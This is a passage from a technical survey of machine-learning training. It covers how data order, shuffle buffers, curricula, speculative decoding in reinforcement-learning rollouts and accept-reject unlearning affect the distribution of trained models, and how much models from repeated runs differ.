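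Programs can break this condition by accident. Suppose a loader fetches two examples at a time and trains on whichever arrives first. If long documents load slowly, the choice depends on the length of documents that have not yet been used in training. In the toy learner, if 8 always takes longer to load than 0, the learner trains on both zeros before the 8, whatever the shuffled order was. The weight then always ends at 4, as it does with sorting, even though the shuffle is uniform. Discarding orders after seeing the results of their runs also breaks the condition.

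### Reordering inside a batch

Rearranging the examples within a batch can preserve each training run, as well as the distribution over trained models. If the update depends on the batch only through a plain sum over its examples, then in exact arithmetic their order doesn't affect it, and every seed yields the same model as before.

Chips often process several texts together and have to pad the shorter ones with blanks to match the longest. A program can reduce this padding by drawing each batch uniformly and then splitting it into groups of similar length, which still computes the same sum.

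The sum has to run over the whole batch. Suppose one group contains 10 tokens and another 90, and the program averages the error within each group before averaging across groups. Each token in the small group then counts nine times as much as a token in the large one, so regrouping the texts changes the update. Reordering may also change which texts receive dropout's random zeros, so the same seed may yield a different model. But the distribution over models stays the same if the program draws the zeros independently and in the same way for every text.

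### Common ways of loading data

The table shows what several ways of ordering the data do to the toy learner.

| How the program orders the data | Final w | Distance from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform shuffle, or its reverse | 1, 2 or 4, one third each | 0 |
| Shuffle buffer of two, reading the file 0, 0, 8 | 2 or 4, half each | 1/3 |
| Random order of two shards, {0, 0} and {8} | 1 or 4, half each | 1/3 |
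| Three draws with replacement | Any whole number from 0 to 7 | 5/9 |
| Sorting upwards | Always 4 | 2/3 |
| Largest current error first | Always 1 | 2/3 |

Changing the seed or the shuffling code keeps the law as long as the shuffle stays uniform. If training passes over the data several times, the law covers all the passes together. A program may draw a fresh order for each pass, or epoch, or reuse the first one. Each epoch's order is uniformly random in both cases, but after two epochs the toy learner has nine possible final weights with fresh shuffles and only three with a reused order.

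*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) reports an extreme case of data order affecting generalisation. LeDoux trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 9,973, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, using about 0.3% of all possible problems. With one random order reused in every epoch, the network reached 99.5% accuracy on unseen problems by epoch 659. With a fresh shuffle each epoch, it memorised its training examples and reached only 0.30% on unseen problems after 5,000 epochs. LeDoux's explanation is that each update alters the effect of the next, and these effects accumulate when the order repeats but largely cancel when it changes.

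LeDoux tried six seeds with a reused order, and all succeeded, but he ran the fresh shuffle with only one. The task is also unusual because almost any fixed order of the numbers has periodic patterns that help with this kind of arithmetic. Language models often see most of their data only once, so a similar gap seems unlikely for them.

#### Shuffle buffers and shards

A full shuffle of a large dataset is slow because it requires reading examples from scattered places on a disk. Many loaders instead read the file in order into a shuffle buffer, a limited area of memory, then repeatedly pick a random example from the buffer and replace it with the next one in the file. *Corgi^2* (2023) describes this method in TensorFlow, a widely used training library. An example near the end of the file can never come out early, so the sampling law is not uniform. *RINAS* (2023) recommends shuffling the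 indices of the whole dataset, which gives a uniform order, and tries to make the scattered reads faster. Enlarging the buffer also helps, but *Exoshuffle* (2022) notes that memory limits its size.

How much a shuffle buffer lowers accuracy depends on the order of the file. *Stochastic Gradient Descent without Full Data Shuffle* (2022) compared several methods on files that keep similar examples together. Training with a buffer gave lower accuracy than a full shuffle but higher accuracy than no shuffling. When the file was already in random order, even reading it from top to bottom gave results comparable to a full shuffle.

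The card argument explains this. If the file is in uniformly random order, a buffer only determines which unread example comes next, so the order of the examples stays uniformly random. Reading the file straight through also preserves this distribution, and it is the fastest option once the shuffled file exists.

The developers need to reshuffle the file for each run if they want several independent draws from the model distribution. If ten runs use the same shuffled file, each run has the right distribution when the shuffle is counted as one of its random choices, but the runs aren't independent because they share one data order. The resulting models will therefore tend to vary less than the baseline's models do. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) found that varying the data order alone gave most of the benefit of combining independently trained models, and *Testing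 the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026) reports large differences in translation quality from reshuffling alone.

Sharded shuffles divide the data into files called shards, then randomise the order of the shards and the order of examples within each. If the program reads one shard at a time, examples from the same shard stay together. For instance, six examples in two shards of three can appear in only 72 of their 720 possible orders. Assigning the examples to shards at random before every run makes every order equally likely.

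#### A cheap formula in place of a shuffle

Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments as they happen, ran into trouble with a shuffle that looked reasonable. While training a model with 32 billion weights, its loader computed the xth item to read as

p(x) = (a × x + b) mod N,

where N is the number of items and mod N means the remainder after division by N. If a and N have no common factor, every item comes up exactly once, and the program never has to store a list.

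However, the formula can produce very few orders. With ten items, it can produce only 40 of the 3,628,800 possible ones. If b is random, each item is equally likely to land in any position, so checking positions one at a time would not reveal a problem. The joint distribution is still wrong because, within each order, neighbouring items are always the same number of places apart in the file, wrapping around from the end to the start.

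Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a run in which the training loss shifted to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text remained stable. The mix of data sources had not changed, and the team concluded that the shuffle was filling batches with related texts. They returned to step 160,000 and switched to shuffling with a Feistel network, a method from cryptography that splits the binary digits of an index into halves and scrambles them over several rounds. The post reports that this removed the shift completely.

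The model's score on a coding test also rose from 29 to 43, but the team had changed the maths and code data at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the shuffle. The original formula would have been harmless on a file in uniformly random order, because it never maps two different orders to the same order. A Feistel network with a limited set of keys cannot produce every order either, but neither can any shuffle that starts from a short seed.

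#### Length and packing

Grouping texts by length within a batch that has already been drawn doesn't change the sampling law, but using length to choose which texts share a batch does. Suppose two short and two long texts are split into batches of two. A uniform shuffle puts the short texts together a third of the time, while grouping by length always does. Shuffling the order of the batches afterward doesn't fix this, because each batch still contains the same texts.

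Language models usually train on fixed-length sequences, made by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into pieces. Shuffling the documents before joining them produces different pieces in each run, whereas cutting the pieces once and then shuffling them gives every run the same pieces. Either method can serve as a baseline, but switching between them changes the sampling law. Padding short documents instead of joining them, or choosing documents whose lengths fit together, also changes which texts share a sequence or a batch. OLMo-core's *Datasets and Data loading*, the documentation of an open training library, describes loaders for both fixed and variable lengths, so a developer can make such a change by choosing a different loader.

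SmolLM3's developers found during training that shuffling documents does not guarantee shuffled sequences. After they replaced their data loader to fix a speed problem, the loss became noisier. The new loader was reading the sequences from each document one after another, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the sequences on each machine, which took about an hour, and used a different seed for every epoch.

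#### Sampling with replacement

Sampling with replacement draws every example from the full dataset, so some examples come up repeatedly and others not at all. When there are as many draws as examples, about 37% of a large dataset never appears. The toy learner's final weight averages 7/3 both with and without replacement, but it can be 0 or 7 only with replacement, so comparing averages would not reveal the change.

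For a short run on a large dataset, the difference between sampling with and without replacement is negligible. The total variation distance between the two sampling laws equals the probability that sampling with replacement draws some example more than once. For 1,000 draws from a billion examples, this is about 0.05%, and the distance between the resulting distributions over trained models is at most that large. For a million draws from the same dataset, a repeat is almost certain, so the bound is close to 1 and uninformative.

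### Curricula and order chosen by loss

A curriculum presents the data in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. A fully sorted curriculum leaves no randomness in the order, so it cannot preserve the law of a uniform shuffle.

Choosing each example by its current loss (the model's error on it) also fails, because the program has to inspect unseen examples to rank them. The toy learner's error is largest on 8 at the start, so a rule that picks the largest error always puts 8 first, and w always ends at 1. If the program picks examples at random but favours those with a high loss, it can compensate by giving them less weight in the update. This can make the average update at each step correct, but it does not in general restore the distribution of updates or of finished models.

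For many recent language models, the baseline is a curriculum. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on 8 trillion tokens of mostly general text, then on 2 trillion with better code and maths data, and then on 1.1 trillion with still more high-quality data and worked reasoning. It used this order because data near the end of training strongly influences how the model behaves. A change to such a procedure has to preserve the staged law. If the baseline shuffles uniformly within each stage, another uniform shuffle within the stage preserves that law. Reversing the whole order would preserve the law of a uniform shuffle over all the data, but it would break the staged law by moving the best data to the beginning.

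### How much order matters in language models

A change can break the sampling law and still have little effect on the models, so the size of the effect has to be measured in experiments. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) isolated the effect of data order unusually well by training on the same set of text sequences in four different orders. Their models had 14 million to 410 million weights and trained on up to 300 billion tokens. One order was random, and the other three sorted the sequences by how common their words are, the age at which people typically learn those words, or the variety of verbs.

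The effects were mostly limited to particular skills. Averaged over model sizes, sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of grammar question by about 9 percentage points, though the 410-million-weight model did not benefit. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another kind by about 14 points. Sorting by age of learning made no consistent difference on these tests. Elgaar and Amiri also trained a small model with the verb ordering reversed, and much of the accuracy gain disappeared.

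Differences between the orders generally shrank as models grew, and a comparison at a billion weights fitted this pattern. The differences also took time to appear, so a short trial could have missed them. The orders looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens, but by 300 billion, the loss of small models trained in random order had begun to worsen, and their output layers showed signs of degeneration that models trained in sorted orders largely avoided.

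Elgaar and Amiri used three seeds per order only for the two smallest models, so some of the differences at larger sizes may be ordinary variation between runs. Sorting also changed when each source appeared. The word-frequency order, for instance, put much of the code early and much of the web text late. This makes it hard to tell whether putting easy text first helps, but the experiment still shows the effects of reordering a fixed set of sequences.

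Other studies report larger effects, with weaker controls. *ZGCM-1* (2026) compares two models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 10 billion tokens, one in random order and the other on a curriculum that moved from simple to complex vocabulary. With the curriculum, bits per byte, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 1.99 to 0.81 on code and from 0.97 to 0.94 on maths, but rose by 0.03 to 0.09 on three general tests. However, the curriculum run also left out documents with extreme complexity scores, so it changed the data as well as the order. Both runs shuffled code at random, so the gain on code is hard to attribute to the curriculum. There was also only one run of each kind.

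*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tries to separate the effect of data selection from the effect of data order. For three curricula whose performance peaked before the end of training, it retrained models on the data used up to the peak, but in random order. These shuffled versions beat training on the full dataset in random order, but the curricula did better still. Order seems to have helped, although measuring each curriculum at its peak somewhat favors the curriculum.

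*Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) tests ordering examples by an estimate of how much each one influences training. On small datasets, it reports gains over random order of up to 12.42 percentage points for one type of language model and up to 4.62 for another. These are the best results among several settings, so a typical gain would be smaller.

These experiments compared losses and test scores, usually from one run or a few runs per order. None trained enough models to compare whole distributions. The results still show that order can matter, especially for small models and particular skills.

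## Faster sampling steps inside training that are corrected exactly

Reordering data in ways that preserve the model distribution rarely saves much time. Speculative decoding can save a lot of time in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training texts token by token, which takes up most of the run. Its accept-reject rule keeps the probability of every text the same and, under certain conditions, the probability of each finished model too. Ullah and colleagues apply a version of the rule to the training steps themselves to remove single records from a trained model, usually without retraining.

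### From rollouts to finished models

Each step of reinforcement learning starts with a set of prompts, such as maths problems. The current model generates several rollouts for each prompt, and their scores determine the update. The next step uses the new weights.

Let s stand for everything that a run carries from one step to the next: the weights, the training algorithm's running averages and the position in the data. The distribution after step t + 1 follows from the distribution after step t:

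Pr[state after step t + 1 is in S] = sum over all s of Pr[state after step t is s] × Pr[a step from s ends in S].

Suppose the training state after step t has the same distribution under ordinary and speculative decoding. If speculative decoding gives every possible batch of rollouts its usual probability at every state, and the update uses the rollouts as before, then the probability of moving from one state to another is also the same. The state after step t + 1 therefore has the same distribution under both procedures. Since both start from the same distribution, by induction they produce the same distribution over trained models, though a given seed will normally yield a different model.

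The batch must have the right distribution for every state the run could be in, not just on average over all runs. Developers can retrain or replace the draft model at any point during a run, because the accept-reject rule gives the target's probabilities whatever distribution the draft tokens come from, as long as the program draws them afresh.

### How much time it saves

In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, an open language model with about 8 billion weights, on maths problems, using both kinds of decoding for each. One version could already reason at length, and the other was the base model, which had received only general training. The draft model was a small network that reads the large model's internal values and proposes three tokens at a time.

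| Seconds per training step | Ordinary decoding | Speculative decoding | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, generation | 133.6 | 87.0 | 1.54x |
| Reasoning model, whole step | 185.3 | 137.4 | 1.35x |
| Base model, generation | 100.0 | 56.6 | 1.77x |
| Base model, whole step | 151.2 | 107.5 | 1.41x |

Whole training steps speed up less than generation does because the update takes as long as before. Even instantaneous generation would make the base model's steps only about three times as fast. Iso and colleagues use a simulator to project that a model with 235 billion weights would train up to 2.5 times faster, but this figure includes the speedup from generating rollouts and updating weights at the same time.

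Speculation can also slow training down. Drafting by looking up repeated phrases yielded more than two tokens per round on average, but generation was slower than with ordinary decoding because checking the guesses took more time than they saved. Drafts of five or seven tokens also slowed the reasoning model. A draft network trained on general chat sped up the base model's generation by 1.51 times, and one trained on the model's own answers to the training problems sped it up by 1.77 times. These choices don't affect the distribution of the rollouts, so developers can tune them for speed alone.

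### What overlapping accuracy curves establish

Iso and colleagues tracked accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, throughout training. It rose from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model and from about 3% to 33% for the base model. The accuracy curves with and without speculative decoding nearly coincided. They take this as confirmation that speculative decoding leaves the course of training unchanged.

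The curves are evidence against gross faults, because a bug that fed badly wrong texts or probabilities into the update would probably have slowed learning visibly. But the curves of two runs from the same distribution should still differ by about as much as those of two ordinary runs with different seeds, and the comparison does not show how much that is. A contest score is also weak evidence about the model's other behaviour.

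Results were less consistent for another exact method. *BubbleSpec* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-weight model with and without its own form of speculative decoding. The final scores differed by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four text-based tests and by 3.2 points on a test with geometry diagrams. Since the method is exact in theory, the larger gap is most likely ordinary variation between runs. The scores can't rule out a bug, but identical scores on all five tests couldn't have done so either.

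The main argument for speculative rollouts is therefore the proof, as it is for ordinary speculative decoding. It is worth checking that a real training system meets the proof's conditions.

### Keeping the draft out of the update

Many reinforcement-learning methods use the probability of each token in a rollout to compute the update. For example, they may multiply a token's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current weights to its probability when the program generated it. Both probabilities have to come from the target. Suppose the target gives a token probability 0.3, the draft gives it 0.6, and the software records 0.6 by mistake. If the weights haven't changed since, the ratio should be 1 but comes out as 0.5, so the token counts half as much as it should. The trained models would then have the wrong distribution even though the rollouts had exactly the right one.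 Iso and colleagues therefore compute all such probabilities under the target.

Training the draft model must not affect the target model's weights either. In Iso and colleagues' system, the draft learns from the target's internal values, and its training signal could flow back through those values into the target. They block this signal, so each update changes the target only in the way the baseline would.

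The rule also has to use the distribution that ordinary decoding samples from, after any temperature setting or similar adjustment, as Xu and colleagues specify.

### When speed decides which rollouts count

Some rollouts are many times longer than others, and chips that finish early sit idle until the last one is done. To avoid the wait, some systems train on whichever rollouts finish first. Speculative decoding can change which rollouts those are, and so change the distribution over trained models, even though it doesn't change the probability of sampling any given text.

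Suppose a program is generating two rollouts and will train on the first to finish. One has 100 tokens that are hard to predict, and the other has 150 that are easy to predict. Ordinary decoding produces one token per round, so the shorter rollout finishes first, after 100 rounds. If speculative decoding produces one token per round on the hard rollout and three on the easy one, the longer rollout finishes first, after 50 rounds. The next update therefore uses a different rollout, and over many steps training will tend to use predictable rollouts earlier than under ordinary decoding.

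*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory on a family of scientific language models, describes a system of this kind. Once enough rollouts have finished to fill a batch, the system pauses the rest, updates the weights and resumes the paused rollouts with the new weights, so one rollout can contain parts from several versions of the model. The developers record which version generated each token and multiply the token's contribution by the probability ratio described above, with limits on how large or small the ratio can be. They discard rollouts whose oldest part is more than three updates old.

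Speculative decoding made rollout generation in this system about twice as fast and training as a whole 1.7 times as fast. The developers use an exact accept-reject rule and say that it adds no further mismatch between the model that generated the texts and the model being trained. This is true for each token given the weights that generated it, but not for the make-up of the batches, because faster decoding changes which texts finish in time and how many updates occur while a text is unfinished. The probability ratios give an approximate correction for tokens from older weights, but don't correct for a bias toward texts that finish quickly.

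A milder version of the problem occurs even when every rollout comes from the current weights. Xu and colleagues compared their method with a system called RollPacker. In their test, RollPacker started 80 prompts when it needed 64, trained on the first 64 to finish and kept the others for a later round. This puts prompts with short answers in some batches and prompts with long answers in others, much like grouping documents by length.

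The simplest remedy is to fix the members of each batch in advance and wait for all of them. A limit on rollout length is harmless if it counts tokens, but a limit in seconds would let through more of the texts that speculative decoding speeds up. The induction argument also holds with a fixed delay between generation and training. Iso and colleagues tested a system that generates rollouts with weights one update old, and speculative decoding made its steps 1.24 times as fast. If every rollout in every batch comes from weights exactly one update old, with or without speculative decoding, the previous weights become part of the state s.

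Xu and colleagues use the idle time without changing the batches. While the slowest chips finish the current batch, the others start generating texts for the next one. Once the weights have changed, these texts serve only as drafts and never enter training themselves. Timing affects the number of drafts available, and hence the speed, but the final rollouts still follow the new weights. On three models with 1.7 to 7 billion weights, the method cut rollout time by 30% to 45%.

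### Old rollouts as drafts

Reinforcement learning often goes through the same prompts several times, and the model's answers tend to resemble its earlier ones. *SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a prompt's previous rollout as the draft for the next. The current model checks the whole draft in one pass, the program keeps everything before the first rejected token, and the model writes the rest. Producing the draft takes no extra computation because the text already exists. For each draft token, q is its probability under the earlier weights and p is its probability under the current weights.

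The usual proof does not cover this use of old texts because it assumes that the draft is a fresh draw from q, made without regard to the target. Here the program trained the current weights on the same texts that it now uses as drafts, so the weights depend on which texts were drawn.

For example, suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B, and the model gives each half the time. Training reinforces whichever answer the model gave, raising its probability to 0.8. On the next pass, the baseline therefore repeats its earlier answer in 80% of runs. If the earlier answer serves as the draft, q is 0.5 and p is 0.8. The ratio p/q is above 1, so the rule always accepts the draft, and the model repeats its earlier answer in every run. A still comes up in half of all runs, so a test of overall frequencies would not detect that no runs switch answers when 20% should.

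The problem is clearest when the weights barely change between passes. The ratio is then close to 1 everywhere, so the rule accepts almost all of the old text. The changed procedure therefore trains on nearly the same text twice, while the baseline would have generated a new text and trained on two independent samples. In a large run, each rollout has only a small influence on the weights, but the updates are designed to make high-scoring rollouts more likely, and the error is not guaranteed to be negligible.

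#### An exact way to reuse them

Exact reuse is possible if the rule treats the old token as a fixed proposal and ignores the probability it once had. Xu and colleagues use this rule for their drafts. If the proposed token is x, the program accepts it with probability p(x). Otherwise it draws a replacement from p with x left out and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Token x then comes out with probability p(x), and any other token y comes out with probability

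(1 − p(x)) × p(y) / (1 − p(x)) = p(y).

This is even easier to see if the program draws a token from p as usual and then checks whether it matches the proposal. If it does, the target has already computed the probabilities for the next position, so the program can move straight on. If not, the program keeps the drawn token and discards the rest of the draft. Either way, the output is an ordinary draw from p, so it doesn't matter where the proposal came from or how much it influenced the weights, provided that the random numbers for the new draw are fresh. In exact arithmetic, this version produces the same text as ordinary decoding with the same random numbers.

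In the two-answer example, the fixed-proposal rule accepts the old answer with probability 0.8 and switches to the other with probability 0.2, exactly as the baseline does.

The fixed-proposal rule has a lower acceptance rate than the standard rule. In the opening section's example with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), it accepts 32% of fresh drafts, while the standard rule accepts 70%. In a long text, the first rejection usually comes early, so a single pass over one old rollout saves little. Xu and colleagues address this by searching a pool of 16 draft texts per prompt for a new match after each rejection. Their system accepted only 22% to 30% of proposed tokens but still produced about two tokens per round.

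In *Beat the Long Tail*, Shao, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) also draft from a searchable store of recent rollouts for the same problem. They report up to 50% less rollout time and matching training curves. Because the stored rollouts have already shaped the weights, a system like this is exact only if it uses the fixed-proposal rule or an equivalent one, and we could not tell from matching curves which rule it uses.

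#### The algorithm in SPEC-RL

SPEC-RL is inexact in a second way. After rejecting a token, the published algorithm continues by sampling from the current model's full distribution instead of the positive part of p − q. The same mistake made B the most likely token in the three-token example. So even if the drafts were fresh and the acceptance test were standard, the rollouts would be biased towards the older model.

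The published algorithm lacks the fidelity guarantee of speculative decoding at every setting that reuses text, although Liu and colleagues describe their method as keeping it. Drawing the replacement from the correct distribution would repair only the second fault, whereas the fixed-proposal rule repairs both.

### Lossy verification

Some methods accept more draft tokens than the exact rule allows, because each extra token saves time. Liu and colleagues multiply the acceptance probability by a factor called lenience, up to a maximum of 1:

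min(1, lenience × p(x)/q(x)).

With a lenience of 1, this is the standard acceptance test. Their default for one common training method is e^0.5, or about 1.65. In the three-token example, that lenience and their way of drawing replacements would give the tokens probabilities of about 0.25, 0.53 and 0.22, though the target gives B, the second token, only 0.3. Shao and colleagues also point out that lenience changes the distribution of the outputs.

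The error can compound from token to token. With fresh drafts and a lenience of 1.65, an accepted token can be up to 1.65 times as likely as it should be, so a given run of ten accepted tokens can be up to 148 times as likely. Real texts will mostly stay far below this limit because the old and new models agree on most tokens, but the limit is too loose to give a useful guarantee about the trained model.

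Liu and colleagues tried a range of settings on a model with 1.7 billion weights and averaged its scores on seven tests.

| Lenience | Rollout speed-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse of old rollouts | 1x | 46.7 |
| 1 | 1.22x | 46.6 |
| 1.22 | 1.86x | 47.3 |
| 1.65 | 2.29x | 48.0 |
| 2.23 | 2.64x | 46.4 |
| 2.72 | 2.91x | 45.4 |
| 7.39 | 3.05x | 41.5 |
| Unlimited | 14.86x | 40.1 |

Moderate lenience looks harmless or even helpful here, but differences of a point or two mean little, because the score without reuse went from 46.1 to 43.8 and back to 46.7 over the last twenty training steps. Extreme lenience clearly did damage. With no limit, every pass after the first trained on the same texts, and the reward rose and fell in a cycle as long as one pass through the data.

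These results weaken the case for using accuracy curves as evidence of exactness, because a method that certainly changes the distribution of rollouts matched ordinary training on average accuracy, just as the exact methods did. It may still have changed something else. On a model with 8 billion weights, the same lenience of 1.65 left the average nearly unchanged (68.5 against 68.3), but the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, was higher (47.7 against 41.2), as it was at all nine checkpoints. However, checkpoints from one run are not independent, and a different training method with lower lenience showed no such gain at the end. The gap may come from reuse or be particular to that one pair of runs.

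A lossy method can be a sensible choice if the developers want a good model and have tested for the properties they care about. It needs the same evidence as any other change to training, because the proof that speculative decoding preserves the sampling distribution doesn't apply to lossy versions, even if they are called speculative decoding.

### Numerical mismatch

Developers usually generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Iso and colleagues, for instance, use vLLM for rollouts and Megatron-LM for updates. The two programs round differently, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token under the same weights. The rollouts therefore come from a slightly different distribution than the one used to compute the update. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which such mismatches made reinforcement learning unstable.

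This mismatch exists without speculative decoding, so it belongs to the baseline, but speculative decoding can alter it. Checking several tokens at once changes the order of the arithmetic. Xu and colleagues also replaced one of the main routines in the generation program with a version that handles short drafts efficiently, and in one test this cut rollout time from 295 to 168 seconds. The new routine may round differently. The rollouts then follow the new program's p, which is close to the old program's p but not identical.

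Small errors per token again add up. In Liu and colleagues' test without reuse, the 1.7-billion-weight model generated 555 million tokens. At that scale, even an error of one part in a million per token would leave no useful bound on the distance between the two model distributions.

The model in *Intern-S2-Preview* contains many sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can make the training program choose a different expert from the one the generation program chose, and the token's probability may then jump. To address this particularly troublesome mismatch, *Intern-S2-Preview* records the router's choices during generation and replays them during training. It also runs the most sensitive calculations at higher precision in both programs.

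A few tokens still get quite different probabilities. For each token, let a be its probability in one program and b its probability in the other. The developers compute

a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. They then swap a and b and compute it again. If either value exceeds a threshold, the update ignores the token.

With this filter, the size of the mismatch affects which tokens the update uses. If a change to the decoding software makes more tokens cross the threshold, the update will ignore more of them, and the accept-reject proof doesn't cover this effect on training. Developers could at least count the ignored tokens before and after the change. A jump in the count would be a warning, though an unchanged count would not prove that the distribution is the same.

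### Correcting a whole training run

Ullah and colleagues apply the accept-reject idea to the weights in order to unlearn a record exactly. The old training run serves as the draft, and the target is a run on the dataset without that record.

Their training algorithm adds random noise to each step. If w is the current setting of the weights, g is the gradient (the direction and size of change that the batch calls for, before the learning rate η scales it), and z is noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the next setting is

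w − η × (g + z).

The program saves the batch, the gradient, the noise and the weights at every step. When a deletion request arrives, the unlearning algorithm goes through the saved steps in order.

1. If the step's batch did not include the deleted record, the step stands.
2. If it did, the algorithm puts a random other record in its place and computes the new gradient g′. This is cheap, because only one record's contribution changes.
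3. The saved noisy gradient u = g + z was a draw from a normal distribution centred on g. The algorithm accepts it as a draw from one centred on g′ with probability min(1, density of u around g′ / density of u around g).
4. If it accepts u, the weights after that step stay as they were and the algorithm moves on to the next saved step.
5. At the first rejection, it replaces u by its mirror image g + g′ − u, discards all later steps and retrains from there on the reduced dataset.

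If every test succeeds, the old model is already a valid draw from the new distribution, and the algorithm returns it unchanged.

In an example step with a single weight, the old gradient is 0, the new gradient is 0.1 and the noise has standard deviation 1. If the saved value is u = 1, the new density is higher there than the old one, so the algorithm always accepts it. If u = −1, the new density is about 90% of the old one, so the algorithm accepts with probability 0.9. If it rejects, it uses 0 + 0.1 − (−1) = 1.1 instead, which is the reflection of u about the midpoint of the two gradients, 0.05. This works because the reflection swaps the two densities, so it moves rejected values from the region where the old distribution has too much probability to the region where it has too little.

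The chance of rejection is again the total variation distance. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, whose centres are a distance D apart, it equals

2 × Φ(D / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example this comes to about 4%, so 96% of saved steps survive.

The old steps are valid drafts, unlike SPEC-RL's old rollouts, because the noise at a given step did not affect the gradients g and g′ at that step. Those gradients depend only on the data and the weights before the step, so the draft is a fresh draw from a known distribution relative to its target. As with any exact unlearning method of this kind, the choice of record to delete must not depend on the trained model.

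The more tests a run needs, the more likely it is that at least one fails. With 100,000 records, batches of 100 and 10,000 steps, a record appears in about ten batches. If the test for each of those batches fails 4% of the time, they all pass about two thirds of the time, so about one request in three leads to at least some retraining. Ullah and colleagues show that for a run of T steps, their step-by-step testing triggers retraining about √T times as often as the best possible coupling would. A single test of the entire run might do better, but they leave open how to build an efficient one.

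### Why the correction needs added noise

The accept-reject rule compares two probabilities for the same item. A language model gives a probability for each token, but an ordinary training step produces exactly one new setting of the weights once the batch is fixed. Removing a record usually changes that setting slightly, so the old result has probability zero under the new procedure and the rule would always reject it. Adding Gaussian noise to the step makes every result possible under both procedures, and a simple formula gives the densities.

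Even then, Ullah and colleagues can't compute the density of the weights after a step when the batch is unknown. That density is an average over all the batches the program might have drawn, and there are more than 10^60 ways to choose 32 records from 1,000. They therefore compare the densities for one particular pair of matching batches. The density of a finished model is even harder to compute, because it is an average over everything that might have happened in the run.

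Ullah and colleagues also give a method that adds no noise and tests the choice of batches. If training never drew the deleted record, the method keeps the old model. Otherwise, it retrains from the first step that used the record. This is exact because the probability of each batch is known, just like the probability of each data order under a uniform shuffle. But the method helps only when training uses a small part of the data, since otherwise training will probably have drawn the record.

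Adding more noise makes the old and new steps overlap more, so more old runs can be kept, but it also makes the model less accurate. For problems where the error has a single valley, Ullah and colleagues prove limits on the loss of accuracy and on the expected time for each deletion. Their proof of exactness also covers neural networks, but developers have to measure the accuracy of those networks by experiment.

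The same test could in principle speed up training in general. A noisy run could take its steps using an approximate gradient that takes less compute, and many chips could then use the exact gradient to check those steps in parallel, as a target model checks drafted tokens. This is difficult for large modern models because the distance D combines the differences in all the weights, so tiny ones add up. If the approximate gradient were off by just one ten-thousandth of σ in each of a billion weights, D would be about 3.2σ and the test would reject 89% of steps. Reducing that rate would take a much better approximation or much more noise.

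The baseline in such a guarantee is also a noisy training procedure. If a developer adds noise to ordinary training so that later changes can be corrected exactly, the noise itself changes the distribution over trained models, and the accept-reject proof does not cover that change.

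## How much models from the same training procedure differ

A change to training that preserves the distribution over trained models also preserves how much models from the same procedure differ. This variation depends heavily on the property measured. Repeated runs usually reach almost the same average error, but the resulting models disagree on individual questions, and some have an ability that others lack entirely.

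### Sensitivity to small changes

Training amplifies small differences between networks, especially at the start. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this by training a small image classifier for a while, copying it and changing the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both networks using deterministic arithmetic and the same data order and image distortions, so any difference between the finished networks had to come from that change.

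Their main measure is the loss barrier. Take two finished networks with weights w₁ and w₂ and consider the networks on the straight line between them, α × w₁ + (1 − α) × w₂ for α between 0 and 1. If L is the training loss, the barrier is the largest value along the line of

L(α × w₁ + (1 − α) × w₂) − α × L(w₁) − (1 − α) × L(w₂).

Training took the two networks to different valleys of the loss if the barrier is high, and to the same valley if it is near zero. If they are in the same valley, averaging their weights gives a network that works about as well as they do.

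Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier. Using a wider and shallower network or raising the learning rate more slowly at the start made training more stable, but doing both did not remove the sensitivity at the first step.

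Since reordering a network's units doesn't change its function, Kwok and colleagues also reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers did not shrink, so the networks probably compute different functions.

Fine-tuning, which continues training from an existing model on new data, is usually far more stable, but longer pretraining doesn't always make it more so. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, on five tasks, and the version with the most pretraining had the highest barriers on two of them. They saw a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on maths problems.

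However, a barrier between two models is weak evidence about whether users would notice a difference, because Kwok and colleagues trained all their networks to a similar level of performance.

### Average performance

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times, with 64 passes through the data per run. Accuracy on 10,000 test images averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points, which would have been a respectable improvement for a new method at the time.

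Almost all of this spread comes from the limited number of test images. Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points. The single best run on the first half didn't beat the average on the second half at all.

The reason is that a run's mistakes on different images are nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did. More generally, let eᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i, out of n images. If all mistakes are independent, the variance of the test error across runs is

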